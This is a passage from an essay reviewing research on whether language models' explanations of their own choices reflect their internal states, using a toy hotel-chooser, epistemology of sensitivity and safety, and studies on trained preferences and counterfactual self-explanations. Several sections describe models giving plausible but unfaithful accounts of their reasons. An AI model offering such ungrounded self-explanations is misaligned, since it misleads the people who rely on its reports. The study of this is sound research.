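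Another restriction is that the mapping must work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low, so it hadn't captured a general method. Geiger and colleagues treat this test as central. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the mapping is contrived, because the mapping still lets us control the network. But they think a good explanation should also help us predict behaviour we haven't observed. They cite work in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would cope with altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency. This standard suits the traveller, who wants to know how the model would choose between other hotels.

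Even linear mappings can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment about a model that correctly matches singular and plural verbs to their subjects. Suppose the model is given an extra neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no connection to anything later in the network. A linear mapping can combine this neuron with the activations that control the verb. Swapping the combined feature between "the man" and "the woman" then changes the verb from "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose it.

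The researchers found features like this in real models. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, had to add 27 and 64. They hypothesized that the model represents whether to carry a one. If so, swapping in "no carry" from another sum should change its answer from 91 to 81. Swaps of this kind often worked when the researchers used a mapping slightly more flexible than a rotation. But deleting the feature reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it seemed hardly necessary for addition. This isn't conclusive, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing part. This is preemption inside a network, where a part can produce an output that would have been the same without it.

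A researcher could make the same mistake about the travel agent. The network might contain some activations that distinguish quiet hotels from noisy ones but don't affect its choices, and others that push it towards B. If a mapping combined the two, the swap would change the model's choice even if the model had picked A because it was first on the list. The researcher could check this by rewriting the listing to put A on a busy main road. If the model still picks A, quiet didn't make the difference, even if the swap changed its choice.

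## When a report depends on what it reports

Suppose a researcher has confirmed that an AI system chose A because it was quieter. The system's report, "I chose A because it was quieter", is then true, but a recording of the same words would be true too. The sceptic's first premise requires the report not only to be true but also to depend on the choice or its causes.

Two versions of the toy hotel chooser can print a sentence about what they value. Both give quiet more weight than cheapness, as before. One has a *weight-reader*, which looks up the two weights and names the feature with the larger one. The other has a *reciter*, which prints a sentence stored during training. Both print "I value quiet", and both are correct. If somebody swaps the weights, both choosers switch to hotel B. The weight-reader then prints "I value cheapness", but the reciter still prints "I value quiet", which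 is now false.

### Sensitivity and safety

Philosopher Robert Nozick built a theory of knowledge on this kind of difference in 1981. According to Oxford Bibliographies' *Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* (2020), he held that a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, she wouldn't believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true. The third condition is now called *sensitivity*. In *The resilience of sensitivity*, Becker and Black explain it as a capacity to tell the situation where a claim is true from the one that would hold if it were false. We can ask whether a printed sentence is sensitive without deciding whether the program that printed it has beliefs, and by this test the weight-reader's sentence is sensitive while the reciter's isn't.

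Nozick also held the person's method fixed. So if the software prints a stock sentence whenever the weight-reader crashes, that backup doesn't count against what the weight-reader prints when it works.

Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended a rival condition, *safety*, which requires that the person could not easily have been wrong. In Sosa's version, if she were to believe the claim, it would be true. This is the contrapositive of sensitivity, but a counterfactual can be true when its contrapositive is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* uses an example from Lewis to show this. Suppose Olga went to a party and Boris stayed away only because she was there. It may be true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but it is false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still have stayed away.

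The reciter can therefore be safe without being sensitive. Suppose the developer checked the stored sentence carefully and then locked the weights. In every situation that could easily have arisen, the sentence is true when the program prints it. But if the weights had somehow been different, the program would have printed it anyway. My belief that I'm not a brain in a vat is also safe but not sensitive. I could not easily have been one, but if I were, I would still believe I wasn't.

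Alvin Goldman's example of a faulty thermometer shows the reverse, a belief that is sensitive but not safe. Mary's thermometer is unreliable but happens to give her correct temperature, 38°C. In the nearest situation where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief, so her actual belief is sensitive. In another nearby situation she reads the thermometer and forms a false belief, so her belief isn't safe. A hotel chooser could pass the sensitivity test by the same kind of luck if the smallest change to its weights happened to crash the program before it printed anything.

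Becker and Black summarise John Greco's argument that we use the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants, who only have to be right in situations close to the actual one. This favours the safety condition. The argument has some force for a traveller using an unmodified booking agent, but less for a developer about to retrain the agent or a researcher about to steer it, because for them different weights are no longer a remote possibility.

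Some of Williamson's formulations of safety are harder for many reciters to meet, because they also count errors that the same method produces about other matters. Suppose Pat draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card reads "Oranges are fruits," and the second reads "America is a province of Australia." Pat's belief about oranges is true but unsafe, because the same method could easily have led to a false belief. A reciter with many stored sentences is in Pat's position if "I value quiet" is true but "I read every review twice" is false. A language model that imitates human self-descriptions, as Gemini probably did when it described writing its poem, is in the same position.

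If a system is deterministic, it isn't obvious what it could "easily" have done. Williamson answers that a ball balanced on the tip of a cone isn't safe from falling, even in a deterministic world, because conditions at the time could easily have been slightly different. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that different conditions would require either a different past stretching back to the start of the universe or one of Lewis's small miracles. With software, many of the nearby cases actually occur, because other travellers send slightly different listings and other runs use different seeds.

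### Likelihoods

Sherrilyn Roush has reworked Nozick's theory using probabilities. Arló-Costa, in *Tracking Truth*, a review of her book of that name, describes how she replaces his counterfactuals with conditional probabilities. Barnes (2006) explains what this implies about evidence. Some evidence *e* supports a hypothesis *h* if *e* is likely when *h* is true and unlikely when *h* is false, and a natural measure of support is the likelihood ratio:

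*p*(*e* | *h*) / *p*(*e* | not *h*)

Multiplying the odds on *h* by this ratio gives the new odds. In the earlier example, the ratio was 3 for the live replies (90% divided by 30%) and 1 for the recording.

The reciter's ratio depends on how it acquired its sentence. Suppose a developer trains half of its choosers to favour quiet and half to favour cheapness. In each half, training stores the sentence that matches the preference in 90% of the choosers and the opposite sentence in the other 10%. A chooser that favours quiet is then nine times as likely to say "I value quiet" as one that favours cheapness, so the ratio is 9. A traveller who reads that sentence without knowing which kind of chooser made the booking should move from 50% to 90% confidence that it favours quiet. The reciter gives good evidence by this standard, though its sentence still fails the sensitivity test.

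The two standards disagree because of backtracking. The probabilities cover all the choosers, including those with a different training history, so they reflect the fact that a chooser that favoured cheapness would probably contain a different stored sentence. On Lewis's standard reading, the sensitivity test keeps this chooser's training the same and changes only its weights.

A report can also be reliable without a good likelihood ratio. If 95% of all choosers favour quiet and every chooser prints "I value quiet", the sentence is right 95% of the time, but the traveller learns nothing from reading it. Roush discusses a similar problem in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* about trials, where the only evidence against a defendant may be statistical. In her view, the issue is whether we need to consider likelihoods or only the final probability that a claim is true. She thinks this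 question also separates her theory from process reliabilism, which explains knowledge in terms of processes that tend to produce true beliefs.

### Three routes to the same sentence

A third reporter, the *onlooker*, is given only the listings and the finished choice, not the weights. It infers what the chooser probably values instead of printing a stored sentence. A is quieter and more expensive than B, so if the chooser picked A, the onlooker prints "I value quiet".

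The three reporters have different causal structures.

- **Weight-reader.** The weights cause the choice and, by a separate route, the report.
- **Reciter.** Training sets the weights, which cause the choice. Training also stores the sentence, which causes the report. No route leads from the weights to the report.
- **Onlooker.** The weights cause the choice, and the choice causes the report.

The table gives what each reporter names as the thing it values, after various changes to the chooser.

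| Change | Choice | Weight-reader | Reciter | Onlooker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
| Weights swapped | B | Cheapness | Quiet | Cheapness |
| Choice overwritten with B | B | Quiet | Quiet | Cheapness |
| Weights moved to 0.55 for quiet and 0.45 for cheapness | B | Quiet | Quiet | Cheapness |
| Chooser retrained to favour cheapness | B | Cheapness | Cheapness | Cheapness |

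Swapping the weights identifies the reciter but doesn't distinguish the weight-reader from the onlooker. Overwriting the choice distinguishes them, and so does the smaller change in weights. After that smaller change, the chooser still values quiet more than cheapness but picks B by 0.57 to 0.53, and the onlooker gets the weights wrong because a single choice is limited evidence about them.

A language model could combine all three routes. It can repeat sentences it learned in training, it can reason from the words "Hotel A" in the text as an onlooker would, and the activations that produced the choice might also influence its explanation directly.

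### Causal bypassing

The last row of the table shows a problem for experiments that test whether a report depends on a state by changing the state and checking whether the report changes. If the change comes from training, all three reporters pass this test, including the one whose report has no link to the weights.

This problem is called *causal bypassing*. The researcher wants the experimental change to alter the state, and the state to alter the report. But the change may make the report accurate by another route, without making it depend on the state. In interventionist terms, training is not a surgical change.

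Suppose researchers train a language model further on thousands of bookings that favour quiet hotels, and none of the examples describes the model. Afterwards the model reports that it values quiet. This report may not depend on the new preference, even though no example supplied it. Each step of training adjusts many weights at once, so the examples could train the network to pick quiet hotels and, separately, to treat the assistant in these conversations as a character who likes quiet. The report would then be correct, but the model would still give it if somebody later removed the preference.

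Removing self-descriptions from the training examples therefore doesn't solve the problem. Showing that a stronger trained preference goes with a stronger report doesn't solve it either, since more training could strengthen both. Studies that train preferences into models have to address this ambiguity.

To distinguish the weight-reader's structure from the reciter's, researchers need to change only the state that drives the trained model's choices and leave its stored self-descriptions alone. Steering might do this, but adding a vector for "quiet" could create a bypass by making the model more likely to write the word "quiet" in any sentence. The best change would have no plausible way to make the report accurate except through the state. As a control, researchers could steer the model with other vectors related to quiet that don't affect its bookings. If its reports still changed, they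 would have found a bypass.

People's reports can be accurate for the wrong reasons too. Someone might read that people judge how common a danger is by how easily they recall examples, and then explain her own judgement that way. She could be right without having noticed anything about how she reached her judgement.

### What an ungrounded report is worth

A report that doesn't depend on the state it describes can still be useful. Forecasters use barometers even though barometers don't affect the weather, and we can likewise use the reciter's sentence to predict which hotels the chooser will pick next month.

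This works only while the stored sentence still matches the weights. Suppose a later update reverses the weights in a random fifth of the developer's choosers but leaves the stored sentences unchanged. "I value quiet" now supports only 74% confidence that a chooser favours quiet, down from 90%. If the update reverses half of them, the sentence gives no evidence about what the chooser favours. The weight-reader's report would remain correct in both cases. Stored sentences can also be wrong in unfamiliar situations, because training can't store a correct self-description for every situation a model might meet.

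A stored sentence is also poorly suited to explaining a particular booking. If two hotels are equally quiet, a chooser that values quiet will pick the cheaper one. "I value quiet" is still true of it, but "I chose this one because it was quieter" is false. A reciter could avoid this mistake by storing an explanation for each set of listings, but it would then have the same weakness as Block's machine.

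This matters if the traveller takes the reply as testimony. In an argument that Becker and Black summarise, Sandy Goldberg holds that when we assess a belief formed by trusting someone, we should look at how that particular speaker came to believe it, and count the speaker's method as part of the hearer's. By that standard, a traveller who trusts the reciter relies on the developer's records, and one who trusts the weight-reader relies on the state that drove the choice.

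### Two definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan propose a definition that requires a report to be accurate and causally linked to what it describes. This excludes the reciter but not the onlooker, whose report depends on the weights through the choice. Some researchers would also exclude the onlooker by requiring the causal path to stay inside the model.

Gemini's account of writing its elephant poem fails the test, and Comșa and Shanahan think imitation explains it better than a charitable reading does. On the charitable reading, "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might correspond to activations that represent elephants, and the rhymes in the opening lines did help to cause the later ones.

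Comșa and Shanahan accept a different case, in which a model judges its own sampling temperature. When they asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes confused it with body temperature. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and to judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a setting of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model reasoned from the style to the answer. Comșa and Shanahan offer these responses as illustrations and say that the model's judgements weren't always accurate.

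Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping patient's temperature, then wakes the patient and hands over the thermometer. The patient reads it and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but the patient hasn't introspected. Song and colleagues instead require *privileged access*, meaning that the process must give more reliable information about the system's internal states than an outsider without special knowledge could get with the same amount of computation or less. Otherwise, they argue, we could learn just as much by asking another evaluator.

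One study tested four models from OpenAI and Google at temperatures from 0 to 2. Each model was asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or one with no specified style, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then judged whether its own temperature was high or low. Whatever the actual temperature, the models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one. In a second experiment, each model judged whether sentences that it or another model had written came from a low or high temperature. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and their overall accuracy was no better than chance.

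These results undermine the temperature case even on Comșa and Shanahan's definition, which requires accuracy. They are weaker evidence about whether a model could report a preference for quiet. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network can detect the temperature only through its effects on the text. A preference that drives a choice, by contrast, is already part of the network's computation.

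A report can also be grounded without privileged access. The weight-reader's report is grounded, but anyone who opens the toy chooser's code can read the two weights just as easily, so the weight-reader has no privileged access. In a language model, an outsider might need hundreds of test bookings or a laborious analysis of activations to discover the same preference. A model that could report it in one sentence would have privileged access, but would lose it if somebody invented an easier analysis, even though nothing in the model had changed.

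We can therefore use Song and colleagues' definition to decide when it is worth asking the model instead of investigating it ourselves. The sceptic's first premise requires only dependence. The claim to self-knowledge in the hotel reply requires more than dependence but less than the definition does, because it compares the model with a traveller who sees only the listings and the answer. The weight-reader has an advantage over that traveller, but the onlooker doesn't, because the traveller could make the same inference.

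### Who is "I"?

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that a language model can't introspect even if its reports depend on its internal states, because it has no lasting subject for "I" to refer to. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the impression of such a subject the "persistent interlocutor illusion". Different data centres may process different steps of one conversation, and the model rereads the transcript each time. Derek Parfit held that a person persists through connections such as memories, intentions and lasting beliefs, linked by the right kind of cause. Zakharova thinks a transcript is too external to provide these connections and is more like a fictional character's diary, which can be full of introspective remarks even though the character doesn't exist.

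Comșa and Shanahan recognise part of this problem. Any model could receive another model's conversation and continue it as if it had taken part. They therefore asked for the poem or sentence and the self-report in a single response, which they treat as the work of one entity. The traveller asks "why?" in a later turn, so the hotel reply lacks this safeguard.

While the same model continues the conversation, attention gives it access to its earlier activations as well as the transcript. Even if the software discarded those activations, running the same weights on the same text would reproduce them, apart from small rounding differences. This may fall well short of what Parfit had in mind, but it means a state behind the choice can affect the explanation.

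Zakharova's second argument doesn't depend on a lasting subject. When I feel hungry, I may be wrong about whether it is hunger, but it makes no sense for me to wonder, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. A model that judges its temperature from a sentence about elephants lacks this immunity, because the sentence could have come from another system. Zakharova proposes testing whether models judge their own output better than other models' output. Song and colleagues made that comparison and found no advantage.

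This argument works well against the onlooker, which would explain somebody else's booking in the same way. It is less clear that the argument works against a report that comes directly from the state behind the choice. If the weight-reader is connected only to its own chooser's weights, it doesn't have to identify whose weights they are.

Zakharova accepts that a system without a subject could report its internal states reliably, but would call this self-monitoring, which a network of thermostats can also do. The traveller could therefore ask, without using "I", whether quiet drove the computation that produced "Hotel A". The answer can depend on that computation whether or not the system has a subject. It still matters which system answers. If a travel company uses one model to pick hotels and another to answer questions, and gives the second only the transcript, the second model can explain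 the choice only as an onlooker would.

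## Reports of preferences and predictions of one's own choices

Anyone can check the toy hotel chooser's report against the weights in its code. People and language models have no line of code that specifies how much they value quiet, so researchers estimate a preference from many choices and compare the estimate with the report. Psychologists developed this method for people, and their results provide a benchmark for language models.

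### How well people report their reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't observe the processes behind their own choices. They argued that people instead explain a choice using general theories about what causes what, so the explanation is right only when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible. In one study, shoppers compared articles of clothing laid out in a row and tended to choose the one on the far right. They attributed their choice to the fabric and denied that position had mattered. Similarly, the booking models in the audit described earlier hardly ever mentioned a hotel's place in the list.

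In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people studied lists of words, some of which changed their answers to later questions. The participants then guessed which words had influenced them, while observers who had not taken part guessed which words would have an influence. The two groups' guesses agreed closely with each other but not with the actual effects. This suggests that the participants judged what had influenced them using the same general knowledge a stranger would use.

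Both the strangers and the people reporting their own reasons did badly, so the study doesn't show that strangers can match people who report their reasons accurately. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that similarity between the two groups' answers is a confounded test. For example, someone might know her own reasons directly and still give the answer a sensible stranger would infer.

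Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied choices much like the traveller's. In each of three studies, they recruited 300 people in the United States, who made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. The options differed in nine attributes. Afterwards, the participants rated how much weight they had put on each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models of decision-making to the choices. The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films.

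Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. With those people excluded, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average prediction was 0.44.

Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, showed each of them all of one participant's choices, and paid them for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people seem to have information about their own weights that a stranger can't easily get from their choices. That information might come from private theories about their own tastes rather than from direct access to the weights. But observers who were similar to the participant in age, background and so on did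 no better than others, which counts against one version of that explanation.

People were less accurate about *how* they had chosen. Only 40% had combined all the attributes into an overall score, while the rest had used shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important one. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the method they had used, compared with 17% by chance. People's reports of what mattered to them ("I cared about quiet") may therefore deserve more trust than their reports of how they decided ("I weighed quiet against price").

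### Training random preferences into a model

A language model that says it values quiet might be repeating what most travellers say. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training random preferences into OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Each character preferred the option with the higher weighted sum, as the toy chooser does with its two attributes. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, without ever showing them the weights.

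To measure what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices as each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind these choices. The estimates correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the researchers had drawn, so the training had largely worked.

Then, in separate conversations, they showed each model a pair of options and asked it to imagine choosing as Macbeth, but to report only how heavily it weighed each attribute. They did this ten times per character and averaged the answers. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the weights behind the trained model's choices.

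| Who reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Model before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model also trained on examples of accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out common sense as the main explanation for the second. The trained models couldn't have copied the weights from their training examples, which didn't contain them. They also couldn't have inferred the weights from earlier choices in the conversation, because there were none.

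However, Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting, and their design doesn't rule out causal bypassing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) write in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than real-time monitoring. Training might even have stored the preferences as facts about Macbeth, which the model used both to choose for him and to describe him.

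The models could also have relied on choices they made silently. Given a pair of condos, a model could work out which one it would pick, without writing the answer, and then assign positive weights to whatever favoured that condo. One such report would be crude, but averaging reports over ten different pairs reduces the error. If the attributes varied independently and by similar amounts, a model that always did this would reach a correlation of about 0.75 with the true weights, well above the 0.54 that GPT-4o achieved. Like the onlooker in the previous section, the model would learn from choices, but these would be made inside the network. Its reports would still depend on its preferences, as the sceptic's first premise requires.

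For the last row of the table, the researchers trained each model on correct reports for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. They then tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences they had not trained. For these, the models had to report the weights they would naturally use when choosing as, say, Jean Valjean. Training on reports raised the correlation for the new characters from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

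This improvement can't come from self-descriptions stored along with the new characters' preferences, because no training instilled those preferences. But common sense could again explain it, since Jean Valjean's natural preferences aren't random. The training may have taught the models to express common-sense guesses more accurately on a scale from −100 to 100. Comparing the models with outside observers, as Morris and colleagues did with people, would help settle this.

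Plunkett and colleagues point out that the trained models' correlations are close to the highest found in people. The comparison favours the models, because they had been trained on 50 or more correct reports and the people had not.

### When accurate reports emerge

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models so they could look inside the network for the cause of accurate reports. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights and trained adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. As before, the training examples contained only choices.

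Models of every size learned to choose well, and the weights behind their choices correlated with the target weights at about 0.9. Before training, all but the smallest model had described their preferences better than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Training changed the choices, and the reports stopped matching them. Only the largest model's reports began to recover their accuracy. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative correlations, so their reports tended to be the opposite of their actual preferences. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

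They then adjusted the training of the largest model and compared two checkpoints, which are copies that they saved at different stages.

| | Checkpoint 1000 | Checkpoint 3000 |
|---|---|---|
| Match between choices and target weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Match between reports and the weights behind the choices | about 0.25 | 0.83 |

At the first checkpoint, the model chose well but could hardly describe its preferences. By the second, its choices were only slightly better, but its reports were much more accurate. So a model can learn a preference without learning to report it, and can later become able to report it without any examples of reports.

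This delay doesn't occur in every model. In the largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion weights, either the two correlations rose together or the reports stayed poor. In Qwen3, the early failure depended on asking for an immediate answer. When the researchers let the same model write out its reasoning first, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, although they tried this in only one run. The model may have used the reasoning to compare imaginary options and generalise from the results. If so, it already had the information it needed at the first checkpoint but couldn't use it in an immediate answer.

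### Where the preference is stored

Each layer of a language model works on the output of the layer before it. Information that first appears in a late layer can still influence the model's choice, but earlier layers can't use it for the same token. If the computation for describing preferences begins in an earlier layer, a preference that appears only in a late layer might affect what the model picks without affecting what it reports.

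Atkinson and colleagues found evidence for this idea by removing the adapter from one layer after another. At the accurate checkpoint, the effects on choices and reports appeared five or six layers earlier than at the inaccurate one. The preferences therefore seem to have moved to earlier layers during training.

One experiment tested whether it matters which layers are trained. It used the Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights and 40 layers, which had failed to give accurate reports when all its layers were trained. The model's reports were much more accurate when the adapter was restricted to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and the rest of the network was left unchanged. When only later layers were trained, the correlations were around zero or negative, so the improvement is unlikely to have come simply from using a smaller adapter.

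These results are hard to explain if a model that learns a preference automatically stores a matching description of it. But a separately stored description might also have to be in an early layer before the model can use it. To find out whether a report is grounded, the researchers also had to ask whether the same parts of the network produce both the choice and the report.

The researchers created 32 pairs of adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the preferences of the same new character from the same examples, but one was added to the inaccurate checkpoint and the other to the accurate one. The researchers kept only pairs in which both adapters chose well but their reports differed in accuracy, with a correlation below 0.3 for one and above 0.9 for the other.

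For each adapter, they used attribution patching to estimate how much each part contributed to the choice. They scaled the adapter's contribution from off to on in small steps, and at each step calculated how much each part was affecting the output. They repeated this for the report, which gave them one list of scores for choosing and one for reporting. They compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they have no overall alignment. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate adapters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.16 to 0.36.

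The location of the most important layer fits this account. Layer 38 contributed most to reporting in both the accurate and the inaccurate adapters. It also contributed most to choosing in the accurate adapters, but in the inaccurate ones layer 49 contributed most to choosing.

Attribution scores only approximate the effects of an intervention, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened directly. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices (its main components) by how much they mattered for choosing, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on reporting this restored. They also did the reverse, ranking the matrices by how much they mattered for reporting and measuring the effect on choosing. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the effect.

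The accurate adapters therefore behave more like the weight-reader, whose choice and report draw on the same weights, than like the reciter. The check also avoids part of the problem of causal bypassing, because the researchers switched parts of a finished adapter on and off instead of retraining it. But a weight matrix contains many numbers, so one matrix could hold both a preference and a separate description of it, and switching it on would then restore both.

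Another weakness of the comparison is that all the accurate adapters were additions to one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones to another. The 32 pairs are therefore not 32 independent tests, and something else about the two checkpoints might explain the difference in similarity. Atkinson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing 100 characters within the inaccurate checkpoint, which described some characters much more accurately than others. Similarity was higher for the characters it described more accurately, but the correlation was only 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

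The traveller also couldn't use this method to check a single booking agent, because the two groups' scores overlap and a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is inaccurate. A model's report might also be accurate but ungrounded, like the reciter's. Finally, each preference in the experiment was a weighted sum of five attributes, and training had put it into a small adapter. A model's natural preferences may be more complex and involve the whole network, and it isn't yet clear whether they would show the same pattern.

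### Predicting a choice without making it

The traveller might ask the agent what it would pick if hotel A cost $300, rather than why it picked A. The answer is easier to check, because someone can change the price to $300 and see what the model picks.

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict features of their own answers to prompts without writing the answers. After this training, each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had the same information about it. This is evidence that the models had the same kind of advantage over observers that people had in the study by Morris and colleagues.

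Binder and colleagues recognised that a model could predict its own choices by self-simulation. If asked whether it would pick A at $300, it could compute its choice in the usual way and then report the relevant feature instead of the choice. This prediction would satisfy the sceptic's first premise, since a model with different preferences would compute a different choice. But it wouldn't explain the choice, just as running the toy chooser twice doesn't reveal that its weight on quiet is 0.7.

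### Finding the change that would reverse a choice

A model could say more about its reasons by naming a change that would have led it to a different answer. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) introduced a test of this ability. They asked models to reverse the sentiment of a paragraph, such as a film review, with as few edits as possible. The edited text is called a *self-generated counterfactual explanation*. Researchers can then give this text to the same model in a new conversation and see whether the model's answer changes.

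The size of the change named in a report affects whether the report is true and how much it reveals. The toy chooser, for example, would switch from A to B if A's mark for quiet fell below 0.6. The report "I would have picked B if A's mark had been 0" is true but reveals little about where the choice changes. Replacing 0 with 0.7 would make the report more precise but false.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to make one of these two mistakes. They tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3, on tasks with two to four features. In one task, the model judged from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. In the other two, it judged whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease. They ran each model on every possible combination of feature values, between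 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew exactly which changes would reverse its answer.

When asked only for a change that would reverse their answer, the models nearly always succeeded but went far past the point where the answer changed. On house prices, o3 overshot that point by an average of 42% of the greatest possible distance between two houses. When it had to make a house expensive enough, it gave the largest one available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. Anyone who knows that bigger houses cost more could give that answer without knowing anything about o3.

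When the researchers asked the models for the smallest change that would reverse an answer, most of the suggested changes didn't reverse it. In the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models found the smallest effective change only 15% of the time.

Mayne and colleagues suspect that these failures occurred because the models weren't trying to predict themselves. They read 30 samples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 70B and found no attempt to work out what its own answer would be. The model often wrote as if the task were about another model that it couldn't examine. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%. Unstable answers don't explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for one model, 91% of its unsuccessful changes failed under every wording.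 Poor arithmetic doesn't explain them either, at least for the models trained to reason, which compared distances almost perfectly.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, report more encouraging results. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion weights, on judging film reviews and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With each doubling in size, a model's edits reversed its own answer 12 percentage points more often. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as evidence.

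Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The difference may be due to the tasks. Changing "terrible" to "great" in a film review would change almost any reader's verdict, so a larger model might succeed because it understands reviews better, not because it knows more about itself. In Mayne's tasks, a model can use general knowledge to work out which direction to go in, but not where its own answer changes. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may do better.

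Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to identify the main reasons for their answer before editing the text. The edits became smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked, but less likely to reverse the model's answer. Someone judging the explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less accurate ones. The traveller has the same difficulty with "because it was quieter", which is a sensible reason whether or not it was the model's actual reason.

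### Misleading examples

A prediction can also change for reasons unrelated to what the model would do. Konrad tests for this in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) by keeping the question the same and changing the accompanying examples. The three models tested, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Konrad first steered each model towards joy, anger, fear or calm and recorded its answers to a set of prompts. He then asked the unsteered model to predict its answers if steered towards, say, joy. In some cases he added misleading examples, which were answers from runs steered towards a different emotion, such as anger. He scored each prediction by its word overlap with the real angry answer minus its overlap with the real joyful one, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive score means the prediction was closer to the answer for the wrong emotion.

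| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Prediction with four misleading examples | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| The real answer under the named emotion | −0.957 | −0.751 | −0.900 |

The misleading examples moved all three models' predictions towards the wrong emotion, although the question named the right one. With eight examples, the scores for Qwen and Gemma rose to about 0.11. Konrad also had the models state the source of the examples before answering. When they stated it correctly, the effect shrank to roughly zero. When he made them attribute the examples to the emotion named in the question, the score was clearly positive for Gemma and Llama but not for Qwen. Llama's score was lower with this false label than with no label, so the labels don't fully explain the pattern.

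Konrad concludes that accuracy in one setting can't show where a report comes from. For any report that depends on an internal state, we can imagine a mechanism that produces the same answers from the prompt alone, as long as the state stays fixed. Block's table of conversations is one such mechanism. Konrad therefore recommends changing both the surrounding examples and the internal state, and checking which change affects the report.

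The effects he found are small, however. The largest, in Llama, was about 14% of the distance between a fully wrong prediction and the real answer. Even without misleading examples, the models' predictions were hardly any closer to the right emotion (first row of the table). Counting shared words may make the predictions look worse than they were, because two joyful answers can use different words.

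It may also be reasonable for a model to treat examples as evidence of how it would behave, especially when the prompt doesn't explain where they came from. The unsteered model is not in a joyful state, so it can only guess what it would write in one. By contrast, when a booking agent has just picked hotel A, the activations that led to the choice can still influence its explanation.

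## Does the report follow the inner state or the written record?

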